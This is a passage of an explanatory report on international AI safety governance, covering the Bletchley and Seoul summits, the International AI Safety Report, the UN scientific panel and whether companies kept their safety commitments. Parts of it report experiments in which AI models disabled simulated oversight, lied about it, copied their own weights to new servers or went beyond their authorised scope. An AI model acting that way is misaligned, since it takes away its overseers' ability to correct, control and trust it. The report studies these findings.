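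Britain had begun negotiating for access to AI companies' models months before the summit. Sunak obtained a promise of access from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and in June he announced that they would give Britain "early or priority access". According to TIME, officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, which allow much deeper inspection than a chat window does. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, and the government dropped the request because it could run the tests it wanted through a chat interface. It also worried that the companies could watch the tests and adjust their models to pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves. The summit brought more governments into the arrangement and publicized it.

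Sunak also turned the taskforce into the UK AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, with £100 million in funding. The United States announced its own institute the same week. Whether these institutes count as a change in policy depends on what they did afterwards. Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead a scientific report on AI safety, which became the regular International AI Safety Report. South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits.

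This was more than many people had expected. A week beforehand, the Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank, described a turbulent run-up in which US Vice President Kamala Harris had only just confirmed that she would attend. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* later credited Sunak with concrete announcements that had not been guaranteed, though none were legally binding on companies. Peter Kyle, the opposition's technology spokesman, said it was not good enough to warn of dangers that could "end our way of life" and then decline to hurry, and he called for binding requirements on developers. Sunak had already responded to this argument a week before the summit, when he asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Testing was meant to provide that understanding, but it gave the government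 no power to stop a release.

### Company influence, the guest list and the People's Panel

Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter to Sunak. They complained that the summit shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI while giving a few large companies a privileged place. The organisers had limited the summit to about 100 participants to keep the discussion focused, and they pointed to earlier events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the industry association techUK. Those events allowed more people to be consulted, but most of them were also from expert groups and businesses.

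The criticism of company influence has some merit. The executives who urged Sunak to take existential risk seriously ran the companies that his government would be testing, and some critics of frontier regulation feared it would concentrate power. In the dispute over model weights, officials concluded that keeping the companies cooperative mattered more than pressing them. Sunak replied that companies should not be left "marking their own homework", so the government needed its own testers. Those testers could not examine a model without the developer's cooperation, so leaving the companies out was hardly an option. But the organisers could have included the companies and still made room for other people.

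Connected by Data, a British campaign organisation, tried to show how members of the public might take part. It convened a People's Panel on AI at the AI Fringe, a series of public events in London the same week as the summit. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits citizens' assemblies by lottery, selected 11 people who broadly reflected the diversity of England's population. They attended talks, questioned experts, discussed what they had heard, and then presented their recommendations.

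The panel's eleven members were too few to represent public opinion, since even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ±30 percentage points. The panel is useful because its members had several days to learn about AI before giving their views, whereas respondents to the July poll had perhaps a few seconds to consider the extinction statement. The panel asked for a global body to govern AI that would include citizens, and for a British system of governance with citizens at the centre of decisions. It also wanted help for workers as AI changed their jobs, and a continuing national conversation that included the panel. Its call for international cooperation overlapped with the summit's agenda, but jobs and a public say in decisions got far less attention at Bletchley Park.

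The panel had no official standing, and governments had signed the declaration before the panel presented its recommendations. Nothing Sunak announced at the end of the summit gave citizens a permanent role. Connected by Data continued to campaign for public deliberation on AI, nationally and internationally.

### Whether existential risk distracts from present harms

Critics also complained that the summit concentrated on hypothetical disasters while AI systems were already discriminating against people, spreading false information and threatening jobs. The government replied in its published introduction to the summit that it did not mean to minimise those problems, and that other international forums were already dealing with them. The declaration mentions fairness, bias, privacy and human rights, though its strongest language is about frontier models.

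The complaint includes the testable claim that hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then asked how worried people were about various dangers. The headlines about catastrophe increased worry about catastrophic risks but did not reduce worry about immediate harms, which was greater throughout.

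This is good evidence against the distraction claim as it applies to individuals, at least in the short term. Participants saw a few headlines once, so the experiments cannot rule out a slower effect from years of coverage. They also don't show whether governments get distracted. People can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, but a two-day summit has limited time and its declaration needs a limited set of priorities. The organisers at Bletchley Park chose to spend most of that time on frontier AI. The public seems to have had different priorities, since participants in the experiments worried more about immediate harms, and Americans explaining their concern to Pew in 2021 had talked about jobs and privacy.

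## Scientific reports as a basis for shared understanding

The governments at Bletchley Park signed a warning about catastrophic harm before they had any joint review of the evidence. To get one, they backed a scientific report, which the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives its aim as a "shared, science-based, up-to-date understanding" of the safety of advanced AI. In the process that leads from public concern to policy, this understanding comes between calling a summit and agreeing to act.

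### Three editions, 2024 to 2026

Bengio had six months to produce an interim version of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* for the Seoul summit in May 2024. In it, Bengio (2024) thanked 75 experts for their contributions and admitted that many important issues were left out or covered only briefly because time was short. He also did not let companies comment, to avoid conflicts of interest, though the report cites their research.

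The first full report came out in January 2025, a few weeks before the Paris summit, with 96 contributing experts. This time companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, reviewed drafts. After the writing ended on 5 December 2024 but before publication, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3. Bengio (2025) added a note on these results to *International AI Safety Report*, describing one as a breakthrough in abstract reasoning that he had thought out of reach until recently. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

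The team issued two shorter updates in 2025. The second covered technical safeguards and risk management. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) dates it to 25 November.

The second full report followed in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) had over 100 contributing experts. It concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the January 2025 edition had covered. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argue that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that other assessments can deal with the rest. The narrower scope excludes some of the public's main worries, such as data privacy, though the report does cover fraud and jobs.

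### How the report is made

The British government published the procedure in February 2024, for the interim version and the first full report. Together with the account of the review process in the 2026 edition, it gives these steps:

1. Each country invited to Bletchley Park can nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel. So can the EU, the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.
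2. The chair sets the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
3. The writers draft the text. Outside specialists review early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil-society organisations review a combined draft.
4. A secretariat collects the panel's comments, and the writers adopt those they consider appropriate. The UK AI Security Institute, the renamed AI Safety Institute, runs the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal.
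5. The chair and the secretariat try to settle disagreements within the panel. If they fail, the chair decides, down to the wording.
6. Panel members see a near-final version. Those who still disagree can ask for a footnote or an entry in an appendix.

Governments comment on the *International AI Safety Report* only through the people they nominate to its panel, whose jobs vary widely. In January 2025 the US nominee worked for the Department of Commerce and the French one was the national coordinator for AI, while China's came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Japan's from Sony. A civil servant's objection probably reflects the government's view, but a company scientist may be speaking only for himself. The report's November 2025 update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says the panel's contribution is "technical feedback only" and does not endorse any particular policy. After publication,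 panel members will "share and promote the findings" in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel.

The interim version records two dissents, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland. He found the general tone "excessively negative" and feared this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also called the neglect of human-rights assessments a significant omission. The other members' reasons for not dissenting are unclear. Some may have agreed with every chapter, while others may have obtained their changes earlier or thought a printed objection was not worth the trouble.

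The 29 countries on the 2026 panel include China but not the United States, which had a nominee in 2024 and 2025. American researchers and companies still took part as writers and reviewers. But the United States is where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, and its government had nobody on the panel to raise objections or promote the findings at home.

### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

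In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio describes his project as inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Scientists write the chapters in both cases, but only the IPCC has government delegations meet to approve its Summary for Policymakers line by line. The delegations decide by consensus, so a single country can hold up a sentence until the wording changes. The scientists who wrote the chapters attend the meeting and check that the new wording still fits the evidence.

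The 2026 edition reports that AI models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms in laboratory tests. If governments had to approve that sentence, a delegation from a country with large AI companies might insist on adding that researchers had told a model to reach its goal at all costs. The addition would be accurate, but it would make the sentence less alarming. Once the delegation had accepted the sentence, its government could hardly dispute the finding at the next summit. Under Bengio's procedure, the chair can keep the writers' wording, but every government remains free to ignore it.

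Bengio's procedure is also faster, but government approval accounts for only part of the difference. An IPCC assessment cycle lasts five to seven years, most of it spent writing and reviewing the chapters. The approval session takes a week or two. In principle, governments could approve a few pages on AI risk every year. Agreeing on the content would be harder, because AI experts disagree about the most serious risks and any delegation could cite that disagreement as a reason to delete a sentence.

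The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise for the AI panel the UN was then planning. An advisory council could amend a report's wording with the support of two-thirds of its members. It would aim to approve the final text by consensus, but a two-thirds vote would be enough, so no single member could block a report. If governments sat on the council, however, they could adopt a text over the objections of the United States or China, and a finding that either country rejects is of limited use as a basis for agreement on frontier AI.

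### Loss of control in successive editions

The treatment of one risk, loss of control, shows how far the assessment has moved. In May 2024, Bengio's team defined loss of control as a future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm. Agents are AI systems that plan and act with little supervision. The table gives the January 2025 wording as quoted in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

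| Edition | AI systems at the time | Expert views on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | No significant risk, because capabilities are limited | Implausible; likely; or low-likelihood but severe enough to consider |
| January 2025 | Lack the capabilities to pose this risk | Implausible; likely; or modest-likelihood but severe enough to warrant attention |
| February 2026 | Early signs of relevant capabilities, but below the level needed | Implausible; or likely enough to merit attention because of the severity |

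In January 2025 the writers replaced "low" with "modest" and limited the forecast to "the next several years". A modest chance within a few years is a stronger claim than a low chance at some unstated time. But they gave no number for either word, and a year later they dropped both "modest" and the time limit. Experts who thought loss of control was likely also no longer appear as a separate group. So the table does not show that experts saw loss of control as steadily more likely.

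The definition changed too. The interim version noted that permanently losing control of some systems need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The 2026 edition covers only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and deals separately with people gradually handing decisions to AI. It adds that some experts give credence to outcomes as severe as human extinction. All else being equal, a stricter definition should make the risk less likely, so if expert opinion looks about the same, some experts may have become more worried.

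The evidence in the reports changed more clearly than the stated likelihood. The 2024 report relied largely on mathematical models in which many goal-directed agents resist interference, because being switched off would prevent them from reaching their goals. Most of that work assumed randomly chosen goals, whereas developers can influence the goals of real systems. The report found only weak support for agents resisting interference under more realistic conditions.

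By 2026, the report could cite experiments with leading models. In one study, models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, and one model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. Models also regularly recognised when they were being tested, which makes good test results harder to trust. The report noted that these behaviours appeared in particular laboratory settings, and that the models typically failed in basic ways or were caught. It concluded that there was still "insufficient evidence to reliably determine" whether such behaviour would grow into a loss of control.

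That conclusion rests on evidence published before December 2025. The writers' judgement that agents could not yet work alone for long periods probably became outdated fastest, since they reported that the length of the tasks agents could manage had been doubling about every seven months. In July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) called behaviour that undermines control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and an early warning of loss of control.

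### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created a second scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, in 2025. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its mandate as documenting where scientists agree and disagree, without taking political positions. Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Secretary-General António Guterres explained in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* that the panel's 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies.

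The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a comprehensive one for 2027. Its main warning, according to the United Nations (2026), is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Johnson, in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, quotes a further warning that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". Harm that AI causes "on its own" would include loss of control, which the Bengio report treats as uncertain but potentially extremely severe.

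The UN panel answers to the General Assembly, whose 193 member states include many that had no part in commissioning the Bengio report. The panel's members write their report themselves, whereas government nominees on Bengio's panel only advise the writers. The UN report also covers the benefits of AI. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) counts seven domains, including health, education, agriculture and the economy. This breadth gives governments that care more about access to AI than about frontier risks more reason to read the report, but it leaves less space for the evidence on any one risk.

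Some of the same people worked on both reports, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Besides Bengio, the Brazilian computer scientist Teresa Ludermir sits on the UN panel and is a senior adviser to the other report. The two groups also describe the policymaker's problem similarly. In the 2026 edition, Bengio's team describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The UN panel stresses the danger of waiting, warning in the summary reproduced in beSpacific's *UN* that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

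### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers can agree on what to study even when they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Singapore brought scientists and companies together in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to set priorities for AI safety research. The 2026 document, by Bengio and colleagues, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Lab.

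The 2025 version grouped the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. In 2026 the contributors added a fourth area, helping society withstand failures and misuse, because more and more incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. One priority is to design tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested.

The contributors argue that companies and countries can share much of this research while giving up little or no competitive advantage. That helps explain why rivals took part, but it also limits what we can conclude from their agreement, because a company can support research on loss of control and still keep training larger models.

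### Testing whether understanding is shared

A government's signature on a declaration, like a person's agreement with a statement in a poll, shows only that the wording was acceptable. A better test of shared understanding would be to ask officials in each country separately, in an open question, what could go wrong, how strong the evidence is and where experts disagree. If they share an understanding, their answers should be similar, and should become more similar after a new edition of the report. Officials could all recognise that experts are divided and still disagree about how likely a disaster is and what to do.

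Nobody seems to have run such a test, but the forewords that ministers wrote for the report are a rough substitute. In 2024 South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, mentioned the possibility of autonomous systems exceeding human control. In January 2025 the French and British ministers wrote jointly about mastering the risks of AI. In 2026 the British minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote about trust, adoption and prosperity without using the word "risk". India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, did mention dangerous capabilities and gaps in the evidence, but he tied safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. Ministers choose their words partly for their audience, so the forewords may reflect priorities more than beliefs. Even so, they do not suggest that ministers were moving towards a common account of the risks.

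Political leaders also emphasize different points from the same science. When Guterres presented the UN panel's findings at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, he described three warnings, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power in a few companies and countries, and the loss of a shared sense of truth. He included systems acting with decreasing human oversight in the warning about speed.

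The texts that governments signed did not follow the evidence closely. The strongest language on catastrophic harm is in the Bletchley Park declaration, which predates the first edition of the report. As the experimental evidence on loss of control grew, the declarations signed in Paris and New Delhi contained less about risk. The November 2026 declaration is closer to the report on one point, the risk that others will remove a model's safeguards. The second report had warned in February that the safeguards of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are easier to remove and that developers cannot recall such models after release. Since the problem was already well known, the match does not show that the report influenced the declaration.

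Lawmakers have taken up loss of control more directly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers should report, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to assess and reduce the risk. The Californian law reflects an earlier state report on frontier AI policy by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and others. Bommasani also helped write the International AI Safety Report, so he may have carried ideas between the two reports, though both groups could have drawn on the same research.

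Governments may therefore cite the report more than they use it. Because it makes no recommendations, a minister can praise it without promising anything. Seoighe, the panel member who dissented in 2024, defended this restraint in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*, explaining that the report sets out the risks so that policymakers can "decide what rules and regulations to apply". The governments themselves wanted this restraint, since the procedure of February 2024 rules out policy recommendations. That answers the criticism that the scientists should have demanded more, but it does not excuse governments that commission an assessment and then leave it unused.

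More evidence would not solve every problem. The 2026 Singapore Consensus states that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. It calls for stronger incentives and accountability to make companies adopt those methods.

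## The Seoul summit of 2024 and whether companies kept its commitments

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second AI summit on 21–22 May 2024, six months after the first at Bletchley Park. By then, governments had agreed that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to set risk limits in advance and not to release a model that exceeded them. These promises had named signatories and a deadline, so they are easier to check than most of what the summits have produced.

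### What the governments agreed

President Yoon Suk-yeol of South Korea chaired the leaders' session, held by video link on the first day. Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, whose text appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ten countries were the G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore, the same governments that had agreed on model testing on the second day at Bletchley Park. The declaration names innovation and inclusivity as aims alongside safety and calls for compatible national AI rules. China signed at Bletchley Park but not in Seoul, as Ritchie and colleagues note, although the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI joined the company commitments.

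Ministers from a larger group of countries issued their own statement the next day. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, they called for protection against "the full spectrum of AI risks", including risks from models already in use. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries also set themselves the "ambition" of developing proposals with companies, researchers and civil society before the Paris summit. This committed them to very little, since a government could meet that ambition by taking part in a discussion.

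The leaders also agreed to link their AI safety institutes in an international network, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. Yoon promised to set up a Korean institute and join the network, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

The British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. All three dropped the word "safety", which suggests that governments had come to find it less attractive, but their work has not necessarily changed. The British institute, for example, still tests frontier models.

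### What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments have eight numbered paragraphs, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI policy documents. In summary, each company promised to:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models are to them.
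3. Explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or protecting its weights from theft.
4. Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below it, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep improving its ability to do all of this.
6. Follow its own rules, and assign people and resources to the task.
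7. Tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. It should still share further details with trusted bodies such as its home government.
8. Explain how outsiders, such as governments, academics and the public, take part in assessing its models and its compliance, "if at all".

The companies also promised to publish a safety framework covering severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

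Suppose a company's risk threshold is that a model must not be able to help a biology graduate make a dangerous pathogen. Before releasing a new model, the company runs tests and finds that the model gives a graduate substantial help. It trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter, and asks its testers to get around both. If the testers fail, the company may conclude that the remaining risk is below the threshold and release the model, but if they keep succeeding, it has to hold the model back. The company itself sets the threshold, designs the tests and decides whether the filter is good enough.

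The text partly limits this discretion. Companies should set their thresholds with "input from trusted actors", including governments, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached one. But the words "if at all" in the eighth paragraph allow a company to comply by reporting that it involves no outsiders. That is much less than the independent testing most of the British public wanted in the government's 2023 survey.

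The companies also reserved the right to change their approaches if they explained the changes publicly. This is reasonable in a new field, where a threshold chosen in 2024 may look misguided two years later, but it makes a revised commitment harder to tell from a broken one.

Before the Seoul summit, in April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four developers that had agreed to pre-release testing at Bletchley Park had not yet given the British institute access, which was reason to doubt that voluntary promises would be enough. When Computer Weekly asked the British government about this and about mandatory rules, the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

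### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined after the summit, for a total of 20. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks their frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table shows the situation in December 2025.

| Record | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before or around the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published one by about the time of the Paris summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
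| Published a draft by the deadline and a full version six months late | xAI |
| Published late | NVIDIA |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

NVIDIA has some excuse for being late, because it was one of the later signatories. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added those signatories to the public list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

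*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had failed to publish a framework, including all three Chinese companies. METR lists six because it puts IBM and Samsung in a separate category. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Neither document sets out how the company would manage severe risks from frontier models, so eight is the better figure.

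Some of the eight might reply that their models are not at the frontier, but the promise to publish a framework has no exception for such companies. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that has fallen behind may have few severe risks to assess. It could still have kept the promise by publishing a short document explaining why it had nothing to report.

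The Seoul deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, which the commitments drew on. Nine of the 12 frameworks came later, most of them by about the time of the Paris summit. Legal duties in the EU and California started only after that, although companies could see the EU's rules coming. Velasco and colleagues add that the summits strengthened the position of safety teams inside AI companies. A government deadline would have given those teams an argument for finishing a framework that their managers might otherwise have postponed.

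### What the frameworks contain

A company could publish a framework that left out the most demanding promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the 12 published frameworks for nine elements. All 12 describe safeguards for releasing a model and some form of accountability. Nine define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

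The Seoul promise covers both development and deployment. According to METR's lists, only six companies had thresholds and conditions for halting both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. So 19 months after the summit, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had published a framework with all the main parts of the fourth commitment.

METR's method is easy to repeat because anyone can look up the passages it quotes. But it records only whether a policy contains an element, not whether that element is strong. OpenAI's framework says that the company will not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Meta's says that it will stop development if a model reaches the company's critical threshold and cannot be made safe. Both count as conditions for halting, although each company decides what is sufficient or safe. METR also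 came up with the idea of such policies in 2023, so it has an interest in their success. It warns that inclusion on its list is not an endorsement.

### Publishing a rule and obeying it

Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework. To check whether the company follows it, an outsider needs to know what its tests found, which safeguards it installed and who approved the model's release. Companies control most of that information, so most public scores reflect companies' documents more than their conduct.

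The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, looks for breaches by comparing companies' frameworks with what they release. Gallagher describes several of its cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

The clearest case involves xAI. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control may be greater with coding models, since they often act as agents. Even if the exception was sensible, xAI announced it only after a model had failed the test.

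The other two cases are less clear. In February 2026 Google improved Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The company first said its evaluations of the older model applied, then added that it had done more. Outsiders could not check these further evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests the improved mode had been running on a new model.

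OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the same month and classified it as having high cyber capability. The Midas Project believes this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It admitted it had no robust way to measure that ability.

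xAI looks worst partly because it set a number. A company with vague thresholds can nearly always argue that it has kept to them, so the present system rewards vagueness. The Seoul commitments were meant to prevent this by requiring thresholds that people could assess, but nobody has the authority to reject one that is too vague.

These cases show that companies interpret their rules in their own favour when a product is ready, but not how often they do so, because the Midas Project looks for violations and does not count the releases in which a company followed its framework. Gallagher also argues for stronger regulation, which may affect her choice of cases, though the xAI figures need little interpretation.

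### The AI Safety Index

The broadest recent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Institute staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas for an overall score, where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

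| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | No | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | 0.65 |
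| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | 0.33 |

If the commitments had changed conduct, signatories should score higher than similar companies that did not sign. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai signed and Alibaba Cloud did not, yet their overall scores are almost identical. Mistral signed but scored below DeepSeek, which did not. This is despite reviewers giving Z.ai and Mistral some credit for signing. Two companies are too few to prove anything, but for these two, signing without adopting a framework made no visible difference. The high scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are weak evidence that the Seoul commitments worked, because all three had adopted frameworks without them. Meta is better evidence, since it published its framework after signing and now ranks fourth.

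The reviewers criticised even the best frameworks. Few have numerical thresholds. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the wishes of its executives. OpenAI reported that external testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. It also said in its survey answers that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. The seventh Seoul commitment is to share details with trusted bodies, but it does not specifically mention incidents, so this is a gap in the commitments as much as in OpenAI's conduct.

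One of the 37 indicators directly concerns the Seoul commitments. The institute describes Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as "substantially implemented" and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Its source for Anthropic is the company's own survey answer. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify such claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and a poor grade may reflect secrecy as well as bad practice.

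The institute also campaigns, and it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said when the index came out that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could have excellent safeguards and do badly on both. The outside reviewers reduce this problem, but the institute chose both them and the indicators. The facts the index reports about individual frameworks are more useful than the difference between a C and a C+. The index is also inconsistent about OpenAI's overall grade, which is a C+ in the text and a C in the table.

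### An earlier set of promises

Companies had also made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, including on security testing and the protection of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned those commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and applied it to what 16 companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over half of the available points. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, for which most scored zero.

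This method is a stricter test than counting frameworks because it requires evidence of action, but it gives no credit for undisclosed work. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft in detail, so many of the zeros may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than weak security. A government could ask for confidential proof, which the Seoul commitments allow for. As with the Seoul commitments, companies kept some of their promises, and outsiders could not verify many of the rest.

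### The promise not to deploy, tested in 2026

Only the fourth Seoul commitment could require a company to give up a product. Two decisions in 2026 show what it means in practice.

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version dropped the commitment in earlier versions to pause if a model reached a threshold and the required safeguards were not ready. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors are doing.

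Gallagher describes two explanations from inside the company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a company that is penalized for finding a danger has a reason not to look hard, and Anthropic may assess risks more honestly without the rule. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, argued that Anthropic could not bind itself alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

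Kaplan's argument is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which makes no exception for competition. The commitments were also supposed to solve the problem of competition, because 16 companies made the same promise at once and none had to act alone. That could work only if each company believed the others would keep their word, but nobody was checking, some signatories never published a framework, and strong competitors such as DeepSeek had not signed.

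The commitments allow a company to change how it meets them if it explains its reasons. Anthropic did explain its reasons and could cite this clause, but it would be a stretch to apply it to abandoning a commitment. Still, the change of policy weakens Anthropic's promise and does not show that the company has broken it. Anthropic would break the Seoul commitment if it developed or released a model whose risks exceeded its thresholds.

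The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. These three and Anthropic are four of the six signatories whose frameworks had contained thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment. The institute's index does not cover the other two, Microsoft and G42. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together under verifiable terms. In Seoul, each company had promised to hold back its own dangerous models regardless of what the others did.

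OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for public release in October, looks more like the restraint the fourth commitment calls for. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

It is less clear that the commitment was the reason for the delay. OpenAI's framework, as METR described it in December 2025, tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Failure to stay within an authorised scope does not fit neatly into any of these categories, so the model may not have crossed any threshold when OpenAI acted. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold back, since customers are unlikely to trust an agent that does things they have not allowed. The delay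 was also short, as OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, according to *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter.

No public evidence links either decision to the Seoul summit. Anthropic's representatives attributed its decision to internal pressure and competition, and the reported reason for OpenAI's was a test result. The summit may have influenced both indirectly by making frameworks and pre-release testing normal across the industry. But both companies had adopted frameworks before the summit, so they might well have made the same decisions without it.

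## The Paris and New Delhi summits: less about risk while concern stayed high

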